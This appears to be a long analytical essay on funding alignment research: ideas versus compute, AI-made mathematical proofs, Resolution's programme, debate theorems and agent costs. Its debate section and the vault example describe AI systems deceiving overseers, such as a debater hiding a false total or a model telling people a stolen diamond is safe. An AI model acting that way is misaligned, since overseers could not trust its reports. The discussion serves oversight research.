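Some alignment work clearly isn't conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. For example, anyone can count how many planted errors a reviewer finds. But deciding what that count implies about a superintelligence's research is conceptual work.

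David Africa argues that the bottleneck is close to the problem of telling which ideas are good. AI is rapidly automating technical execution, he says, and the hard parts left are choosing which directions matter and turning vague worries into precise questions. AI can suggest ways to make a worry precise, but he doesn't think it can yet replace human judgement about whether a version captures the right concern.

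The claim that alignment lacks ideas therefore still holds in a different form, because the field may soon have plenty of proposals but no trustworthy way to recognise a good one where people can't check the results. Agents could also propose ways of judging, but somebody would have to judge those. Resolution hopes theory will help, and thinks "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" in deciding which automated research is promising. A sound theory could do that, but people would first need to recognise that it was sound.

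There may be a way out of this circle. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault wanted to know which thermometers to trust, but he had no true temperature to compare them with. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another across a wide range of temperatures, and rejected the types that didn't. Alignment researchers could sort methods of judging ideas in a similar way, by testing them on many questions with known answers and dropping the ones that fail.

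The new claim also gives funders more to do than the old one did, because such comparisons need money and computing power and can begin without a genius. How much the comparisons can achieve is uncertain. Ten tests may agree because they share a false assumption, just as thermometers that agree may all be wrong in the same way. And people can only plant mistakes they already know about in a paper, so even a reviewer who finds every planted error might miss kinds nobody has thought of.

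## Do AI proofs in mathematics show that conceptual breakthroughs can be bought?

Mathematics used to be the standard example of work that depends on rare insights. Soares drew on it when he argued that some research takes years no matter how many people help. In 2026 AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems at a pace that surprised almost everyone, so the field is now a good test of whether money and chips can produce conceptual breakthroughs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the half-year that ended with the solution of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released hundreds more results in October.

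### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It is the claim that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130, while √x is 1,000.

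In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prized such problems partly because they were fairly sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between unconnected areas. Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

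Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says that he and Claude combined two quite different ideas in a toy setting, and that he then found the real setting that matched it. After that, Claude supplied tens of steps that left him in awe and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of those steps shows what kind of contribution this was. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros are hard to find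 over the whole numbers because detecting them takes something like calculus, and whole numbers can't be differentiated the way polynomials can. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

That surely counts as an idea. Claude had also produced something like one in August, as a by-product of a failed attempt on the hypothesis itself. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic more modestly described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

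The speed counts against the view that theoretical work can't be hurried. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had just announced, and ends on 16 November. Each step still had to wait for the one before, but for days rather than years. But Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres 2026, *No. 035*). People had therefore finished much of the slow work before Claude began. Alignment researchers can borrow from computer science and game theory, but they have no comparable stock of theory about their own problem.

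### Checking it, and paying for it

Alpöge published no readable paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on four grounds:

- Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
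- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written programs accepted the logic.

One of those programs checked the entire proof in 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version about 200 times shorter. That version also passed (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

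Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much compute the work took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that it took at least 1,000 times the compute the blog's author had used, for $1,300, on a smaller problem. At the same price, the work would have cost at least $1.3 million, which an alignment funder could afford. But this figure rests on one blogger's guess and leaves out what Anthropic spent on training Claude.

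Checking a proof is much easier than understanding it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Soares, who wants "understanding and mastery" of alignment, could fairly reply that mathematicians have a solution they don't yet understand.

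Anthropic bought a breakthrough in the sense that chips, a model and a salaried mathematician produced one. It is less clear whether anyone could have counted on that result in advance. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had put the chance of AI solving any further Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10%. Expertise like Alpöge's may also have been as scarce as the chips. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Many problems evidently no longer need such guidance, though the most famous one was solved with it.

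### Ten billion billion curves

Machines have also searched for record-breaking elliptic curves, with less dramatic results. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists want the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. One solution of y² = x³ − 2 is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, another solution in fractions. Drawing more lines in this way yields all the others. This curve has rank 1 because one starting point is enough. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent ones, and so on.

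In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve with a rank of at least 28, and it took him and Zev Klagsbrun another 18 years to reach 29. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude then beat the record in days. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank 30 and 31. By 19 November the record was 32. According to an estimate in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the searchers had tried about 10 billion billion curves and found three that reached rank 32.

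All the new record curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work about as well. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks answering this would take "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected new records every week after August, which would have suggested that somebody had a secret method for reaching any rank. They never came, and Combes concludes that no person or computer has even a hint of such a method.

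This is close to what people mean when they say that alignment lacks ideas. Compute raised the score, but the basic question stayed open. However, *Quanta Magazine* published those remarks one day before Alpöge released his proof, so the lack of an idea one month is weak evidence that it will still be missing the next.

### Solving a problem and stating one

Alpöge and the people who searched for curves all started from questions that had already been stated precisely. Riemann's question was 167 years old. Its translation into Lean is only a few lines long, and people who couldn't follow the 17 million lines of proof only had to trust those few lines.

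A vague problem takes more work than that. Somebody has to state it precisely in a way that captures what people care about, and somebody may also have to build a theory, with concepts and results that let others attack a whole family of problems.

Machines are clearly good at solving stated problems, and very good when a human proof already exists. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians began a multi-year effort in 2024 to write a proof in Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The evidence that machines can develop new theory is more mixed. Claude's chain of theta lifts may belong to a theory that other people can use, but someone first has to extract that theory from the proof.

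There is less evidence that machines can find the right statement to prove. The August result is slight evidence that they can, because Claude failed at its assigned task but came across a smaller result and offered to write it up. But it was working in a subject where mathematicians had spent more than a century deciding which questions matter.

Alignment needs all of this work, but its greatest shortage is probably of good statements to prove. Suppose we define an honest AI as one whose answers people would accept after reviewing all the evidence they have. An AI system might prove that some training method always produces an AI that meets this definition, and Lean might verify the proof. But the human simulator from the vault example also meets the definition, so the trained AI could still say the diamond is safe after a thief has taken it.

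Even mathematicians can lose track of what a certificate covers. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A successful check of the Lean version may therefore be no evidence that the written proof is correct. The same mismatch could easily occur with a theorem about honesty, which is less well defined than the Navier–Stokes problem.

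The proofs may make the imbalance worse. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the Riemann proof will generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky thinks includes making better AI. If he is right, these methods will help capabilities research more than they help the parts of alignment that nobody can test. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the talent needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

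Making proofs easier to produce could still help people find better statements, since mathematicians often judge a definition by what follows from it. If a proposed definition of an agent turns out to include thermostats, its inventor can quickly drop it. Machines could work out the consequences of hundreds of definitions, leaving people to notice which consequences are absurd. That takes judgement, but less than inventing the definition does. Given how badly forecasters did on the Riemann hypothesis, nobody should be very confident that machines won't soon choose good definitions themselves.

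### What Resolution is betting on

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is the main attempt to combine machine-made mathematics with conceptual work on alignment. Its founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving oversees the research, and Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A grant from Coefficient Giving, part of it conditional, covers the $100–150 million it set out to raise. If it can show that running many automated investigations in parallel works, it wants to raise at least ten times as much, largely to pay for the many tokens it expects to need.

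Resolution also uses its estimate that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" to argue that theory makes more automation possible. The estimate might be right because a proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, while tests can miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. If it meets a million such situations a day, it could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

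Formal proofs also suit bulk production. If AI agents submit 1,000 proofs and ten are valid, a checker passes only those ten. With ten times as many attempts of the same quality, it passes a hundred. Unlike the human reviewers in the earlier example, it lets no invalid proofs through. But passing the checker doesn't show that a theorem matters. Resolution also plans to use models for informal mathematics, and considers even a "pseudo-proof" worth hundreds of experiments. People would have to judge those arguments themselves, which would lose much of the advantage of automatic checking.

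The research bets fall into five areas:

- **Scalable oversight:** ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are, such as debate.
- **Learning theory:** how training shapes what a network learns, including singular learning theory, the speciality of Timaeus.
- **Heuristic arguments:** mathematical explanations of what a model knows, and estimates of how likely its rare behaviours are.
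- **Game theory:** how agents respond to incentives and to one another.
- **Personas:** simple patterns that underlie a model's varied behaviour.

Resolution doesn't consider any of these highly likely to succeed alone, and it put them in one organisation so that progress in one can fill a gap in another. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene during training, and scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for.

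Resolution acknowledges that theory can guarantee little. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training procedure's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low, given enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution isn't trying to fill that gap. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It describes its future theories and proofs as "toy" and accepts that another experiment could always add something to them. It also isn't confident that automation will work in time. If its researchers find only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly, which is one reason they didn't join an AI company.

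When Resolution launched, its best evidence that models could do mathematical research was the Erdős result. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs have since made that claim much more plausible. Resolution is also betting that somebody will know what to prove, and the proofs give less support for that. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it says that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

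### A debate about a million numbers

Debate is one of the few alignment proposals supported by theorems. To see how such a theorem works, suppose there are two AI systems, Ann and Ben. Ann claims to know the total of a million numbers, and a human judge has time to look up only one of them.

1. Ann splits the list in half and states a subtotal for each half. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to her total.
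2. Ben picks the half whose subtotal he disputes.
3. Ann splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way.
4. After at most 20 rounds one number is left. The judge looks it up, and Ann wins if she stated it correctly.

If Ann's total is wrong, at least one of her two subtotals must be wrong, so Ben can keep picking a wrong one until only a single wrong number is left. If her total is right, she can tell the truth throughout and Ben can't win. The judge reaches the right verdict after 20 additions and a look at one number.

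In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved, far more generally, that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer with limited memory could answer, even if the computer would need an extremely long time. A judge who checks a single answer without a debate can settle only questions whose answers are quick to verify.

The word "perfectly" matters a lot here. Suppose Ann's total is wrong, she hides the error in one half each round, and Ben has a fixed probability of picking that half. He has to pick correctly in all 20 rounds.

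| Ben's chance of picking the right half | Chance that he exposes the false total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

This debater is right 95% of the time but still lets most false totals through. The theorem guarantees that good play exists, but developers have to produce it through training. Resolution writes that debate is useless if its safe outcomes "cannot be reached by practical training", and calls for using learning theory and game theory to work out which outcomes training does reach.

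The judge also needs a fact to look up at the end of a dispute. If the dispute is about a total, that fact is a number on a list, but a dispute about whether a plan is good for people may end with a question that the judge gets wrong. The theorem also covers only what Ann tells the judge, so she could be honest in every debate and still behave badly when a customer gives her a different job.

AI systems could probably help with some of this soon. Resolution notes that research on heuristic arguments keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how difficult problems are to compute, and that other researchers in that field may be able to settle them. AI systems now solve stated problems of this kind. But nobody has yet turned "training will teach Ben to play well enough" into a statement that is both precise enough to prove and realistic enough to rely on.

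## How should a budget be divided between researchers and machines?

AI agents already do some alignment research much faster than people, but that doesn't tell a funder how much faster the whole field could go. Let s be the share of the work that nobody can speed up. If the rest runs k times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With k = 100, the work goes about 9 times faster if s is 0.1, but only about twice as fast if s is 0.5. Infinitely fast machines would raise those figures only to 10 and 2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about parallel processors in 1967.

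People who disagree about whether missing ideas hold back alignment mostly disagree about s, the share of research time that machines can't save. Those who expect agents to find the missing concepts by trying thousands of combinations would put it at 0.1 or lower. Soares, who thinks the right concepts come from a few people working for years, might put it at 0.9, in which case machines would save at most a tenth of the time.

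Thomas Kwa of METR applied the same reasoning to programming at Anthropic. If half the work isn't coding and nobody can skip that half, faster coding can at most double useful output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The value of s can also fall as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. Suppose that share is now 0.5 and the technology level doubles twice. If μ is 1, the share falls to 0.125 and the maximum speed-up rises from 2 to 8. If μ is 0.2, the share falls only to 0.38 and the maximum rises to 2.6. Nobody has measured μ for alignment, and it could be much lower for choosing definitions than for running experiments.

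The work that machines can't do will take up most of researchers' time. With s = 0.5 and k = 100, it would fill 99% of the new, shorter schedule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that the least automatable tasks will become the important bottlenecks in the company's own research, with compute as another limit. A laboratory hiring for the next few years should therefore look for people who are good at those tasks.

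### Can compute replace labour?

The speed-up formula assumes that people and machines do separate parts of the work. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a laboratory trying to minimize its costs to use 2% more compute per worker. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other when σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1.

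Suppose research labour, human or artificial, grows a hundredfold while the compute for experiments stays the same, and the standard formula gives the two inputs equal weight. Research effort then grows 10-fold if σ is 1, about 2-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0. The result for σ = 0.5 is the same as the speed-up formula gives with s = 0.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The simpler of the paper's two models gave a σ of 2.58, which would make research effort in the example above grow about 35-fold.

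Their other model uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models have grown so quickly that the cost of an experiment near the frontier has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. This model gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

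The same data therefore support nearly opposite conclusions, and there were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that using a fixed ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant.

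Even a reliable estimate would need to be applied cautiously to alignment. These companies were mostly making AI more capable, which often takes large training runs, whereas Carlsmith expects many alignment experiments to need much less compute. The model also treats all researchers as interchangeable, which Soares denies. It measures how companies combined their inputs, so it can't show whether any combination would have produced a new concept.

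### What $100 million buys

Anthropic has published hourly costs for people and agents doing the same kind of alignment research. Its August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, puts its human researchers at $150 an hour and an agent at roughly $4. The $4 covers only inference, the cost of running the agent's model. For its April study of weak-to-strong supervision, Anthropic reported $22 an hour per agent, including the cost of training models in the experiments.

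| | Price per hour | Hours for $100 million | Working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $150 | 0.67 million | 330 |
| Agent, with training (April) | $22 | 4.5 million | 2,300 |
| Agent, inference only (August) | $4 | 25 million | 12,500 |

An agent's hour is not equal in value to a researcher's, though, and the ratio depends on the task. If a problem has a score, an agent can use an extra hour to test another variant. But the two agents that tried to write machine-learning papers, a task without a score, gave up their main aims within ten hours, and more time would have helped little.

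Comparing what the same money achieved is more informative. If the two researchers in the April study worked eight-hour days for their seven days, their time would have cost about $16,800 at $150 an hour. The agents cost slightly more and recovered about four times as much of the gap. In August, the inference for five agents working a full 48 hours would have cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher to spend eight hours on an idea. Neither August figure includes the chips for training.

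These totals leave out the cost of building the tests. If choosing and validating the benchmarks for one failure took 1,000 hours, that work would cost $150,000, about 150 times as much as the inference for one run. The expense is worthwhile if many agents reuse the benchmarks, but the whole project can be expensive even when the agents are cheap to run.

### What OpenAI's agents do, and what they cost

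OpenAI's agents completed 46% of ordinary research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone.

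A 46% success rate can save a lot of time or none. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. If checking takes half an hour, she spends on average

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

If checking takes two hours, she spends 3.6 hours and would have finished sooner without the agent. Delegating saves time only when checking takes less than the agent's success rate times the length of the task, which here is about 1.4 hours. People can often check code by running it, but checking whether an experiment measures honesty may take longer than designing the experiment.

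These agents are also expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported figures of more than $600 and more than $7,000. A researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so an outside laboratory that matched the median use would spend twice as much on each researcher's agents as on the researcher.

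Over 250 working days, the agents would cost $600,000 and the researcher $300,000. A budget of $100 million would then pay for 111 researchers with agents for a year, instead of 333 without, so the agents would have to triple each person's output to be worth it. In OpenAI's own survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents, EconoTimes reports. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without, so agents add only about two-thirds to each person's output. At list prices, the agents would then be worth buying only for researchers who cost at least $900,000 a year.

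OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and a hypothetical question is a crude way to measure value. An alignment laboratory could also get much of the benefit with cheaper models and fewer agents. Still, even in the same month, agents can be well worth their price on a problem with a good metric but not as general assistants.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the best-known plan to spend heavily on machines for alignment. It promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale it up. It planned to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

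OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only compute the company had already secured. If OpenAI's stock of compute had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been less than 1% of the total by 2026. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would have a fifth of those machines for all four years or a fifth of their output spread over the whole period.

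In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. A few days later, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike then joined Anthropic, which has since run the kind of experiments he had planned.

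This history provides little evidence about whether compute can solve alignment, since the team apparently never got enough to find out. But it is a reason to be wary of promises from a company whose alignment researchers compete for chips with the people who build and sell its products. The company could make a firmer promise by specifying a number of chip-hours each quarter and letting an outsider check that the team received them.

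The number of workweeks OpenAI's researchers contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face.

### If machines can't supply the ideas

Suppose first that the field needs ideas that only people can produce. When people and machines do separate parts of the work and both parts are necessary, falling machine prices should shift the budget towards people.

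Let H be spending on people and M be spending on machines, and let r be how much more work a dollar buys from machines than from people. The total time is proportional to s/H + (1 − s)/(rM). For a fixed budget, the time is shortest when the share spent on people is

√(sr) / (√(sr) + √(1 − s))

If an agent-hour at $22 did as much of the machines' part as a researcher-hour at $150, r would be about 7.

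| Share of work only people can do (s) | Best share of budget for people, r = 7 | Best share for people, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 91% |

As machines get cheaper, they can finish their part of the work quickly on a small budget, which leaves a larger share of the money for the slower human part. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) similarly suggests that, in research generally, the best path might involve investing more in scientists if compute can't easily replace them.

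The calculation assumes that doubling the number of people halves the time the human part takes. If the work is serial or only a few people can do it, hiring soon stops helping. In that case, a funder should offer a few people with different approaches secure funding for years. At $300,000 a year each, $100 million would support 33 people for a decade. A funder with a very large budget would be foolish to spend the rest on agents just because there was nobody left to hire.

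Such a funder might do more good by trying to give alignment research more time. MIRI reached this conclusion after two decades of looking for the ideas itself. In 2020 it began winding down its main research programme because progress was slow, and in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Later that year its agent theory researchers left to continue their work elsewhere.

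A delay is valuable partly because it gives everyone in the field extra time. For a field of 1,000 people who cost $300,000 a year each, a one-year delay provides research time worth $300 million. On that basis, a campaign with a 1% chance of winning a year's delay would be worth about $3 million. It would be worth more if the work has to be done in sequence, since no amount of hiring could replace the extra year, and less if nobody has a promising way to use the time.

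Like MIRI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for delay. In September he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But a narrow restriction may mostly move the work elsewhere. In August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and the number of chips allotted to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Nearly as many chips were used for AI as before, though the restriction may still have delayed the most capable models.

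### If machines can supply the ideas

Now suppose that agents can find the missing ideas if they get enough attempts. A funder should then pay people mainly to state problems and build trustworthy scores, and spend most of the remaining money on agents and experiments. The balance between agents and experiments still matters. In a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to

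labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes AI agents and compute means the chips that run experiments. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. If a laboratory takes prices as given, this formula implies spending 55% of the budget on labour and 45% on experiments, however cheap either becomes. The exponents are guesses about capabilities research, and alignment work that needs few experiments would have a smaller one for compute.

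Timing matters more for machines than for people because the price of machine work is falling quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. At that rate, a funder who waits a year could run at least five times as many agents of today's quality for the same money. If the delay carried a 20% chance that the results would come too late to matter, waiting would still buy four times as much useful agent work on average. Waiting to hire a researcher, at the same risk, would lose 20% of the value on average.

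This is a good reason to postpone routine agent work, but not the projects that others will build on. A benchmark that people finish this year can guide every agent that runs next year. The newest models may also stay expensive even as older ones get cheaper. OpenAI's bills rose steeply in 2026 despite the general fall in prices.

### The same machines speed up capabilities

The strongest objection to relying on agents is that AI companies use them to make AI more capable. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck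 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute causes some of the acceleration.

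In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

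Whether alignment is solved in time depends on how much machines speed it up compared with capabilities research. Suppose that at the old pace dangerous AI was ten years away and alignment needed nine. If machines make capabilities research twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives in five years, so alignment has to go at least 1.8 times faster. If agents do their share of the alignment work 100 times faster (k = 100), that is possible only if the share people still have to do (s) is below about 0.55. If people still have to do 70% of the work, alignment takes more than six years, which is too late even though agents have sped it up.

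So a funder needs to know that agents help alignment research nearly as much as they help capabilities research, which has easier tests. An alignment funder has little control over what AI companies buy, but can avoid paying for general tools that those companies would use at least as well. For example, better ways to detect dishonesty are safer to fund than a better system for running any kind of experiment. If capabilities research is advancing faster than alignment research anyway, funding efforts towards a slowdown becomes more valuable, and Tadepalli argues that his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

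### If judging is scarce

If agents produce plenty of good ideas but nobody can tell which ones are good, most of the budget should go to assessment. Suppose an agent takes four hours to produce an idea, at $22 an hour, and a researcher takes eight hours to assess it, at $150 an hour. Each idea then costs $88 to produce and $1,200 to assess. If a funder split $100 million equally between the two, agents would produce about 568,000 ideas and researchers would assess fewer than 42,000 of them. To have every idea assessed, the funder should spend 93% of the budget on assessment, and the full $100 million would then cover producing and assessing about 78,000 ideas.

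Reading more ideas is only worthwhile if the readers can tell which are good. Better ways of judging ideas would make all later reviews more useful, so some of the money should go to testing reviewers on planted errors and comparing their verdicts with known answers. AI agents can help by repeating experiments, looking for flaws and weeding out proposals that fail clear tests. But a funder shouldn't treat approvals from several agents as independent evidence if the agents all use the same model.

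This money is also hard to spend quickly, because the people who can already assess safety arguments are often those funders most want to produce ideas. If each of them can either find one good idea a year or stop reviewers elsewhere from approving ten bad ones, it isn't obvious which job they should do.

### If resources are scarce

The simplest case is a field that has good ideas and people who can recognise them, but too little money to pursue them. The funder should pay for the best projects first, whether they need salaries or chips, and stop when the next one is not worth its cost. If all of the Alignment Project's £27 million went to its 60 winners, they received an average of £450,000. Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down at the same average would have cost about £18 million.

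A funder who can't tell whether a laboratory needs people or compute could ask how it would use each. An extra researcher will lengthen the queue if the team already waits weeks for chips, while more chips won't help if the existing ones sit idle. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher valued the agents at 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount, which suggests that losing a given percentage of compute would hurt more than losing the same percentage of staff. An alignment team that mostly writes proofs would probably say that losing staff would hurt more.

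### Spending without knowing which case is true

A funder rarely knows which input is scarce. If each doubling of spending on the scarce input adds the same amount of progress, and spending on the others adds nothing, the best policy is to divide the money in proportion to the probability that each input is the scarce one. A funder who thinks there is a 40% chance that human ideas are scarce would spend 40% of the budget on people who might have them. The rule is crude because some spending helps whichever input is scarce. For example, a person who can turn a vague worry into a testable question is useful whether people, AI agents or both answer it.

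It is also worth paying to find out. Suppose that there are two equally likely cases, that money spent on the right input produces 10 units of progress, and that the same money spent on the wrong one produces 2. Any split produces 6 on average. A trial that costs 5% of the budget and picks the right input three times out of four raises the average to

0.95 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2) = 7.6

For alignment, the trial could give a group of researchers and a group of agents $500,000 each to work on the same problem, with the same feedback and as many attempts as they can afford. At the prices above, that pays for about 3,300 researcher-hours or 22,700 agent-hours. The problem should be one where published methods work badly, and experts should judge the results without knowing who produced them. A third group of researchers working with agents, on the same budget, would probably be the most informative,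 because most people will work that way.

A funder with $100 million who finds all four cases plausible might start roughly like this:

| Amount | Use |
|---|---|
| $45 million | 30 researchers for five years, chosen partly for their disagreements |
| $15 million | Agents and chips for those researchers |
| $15 million | Reviewers, repeat experiments and research on judging |
| $10 million | Work towards a slowdown |
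| $5 million | Trials that compare people, agents and mixed teams |
| $10 million | Reserve, to spend after the first trials |

Each researcher would have about $400 per working day for agents and experiments, a sixth of what the median OpenAI researcher used on agents alone. That amount looks low to anyone who thinks machines can supply the ideas, but it should buy several times as much next year, while a researcher who needs five years to develop an approach can't make up for a late start.

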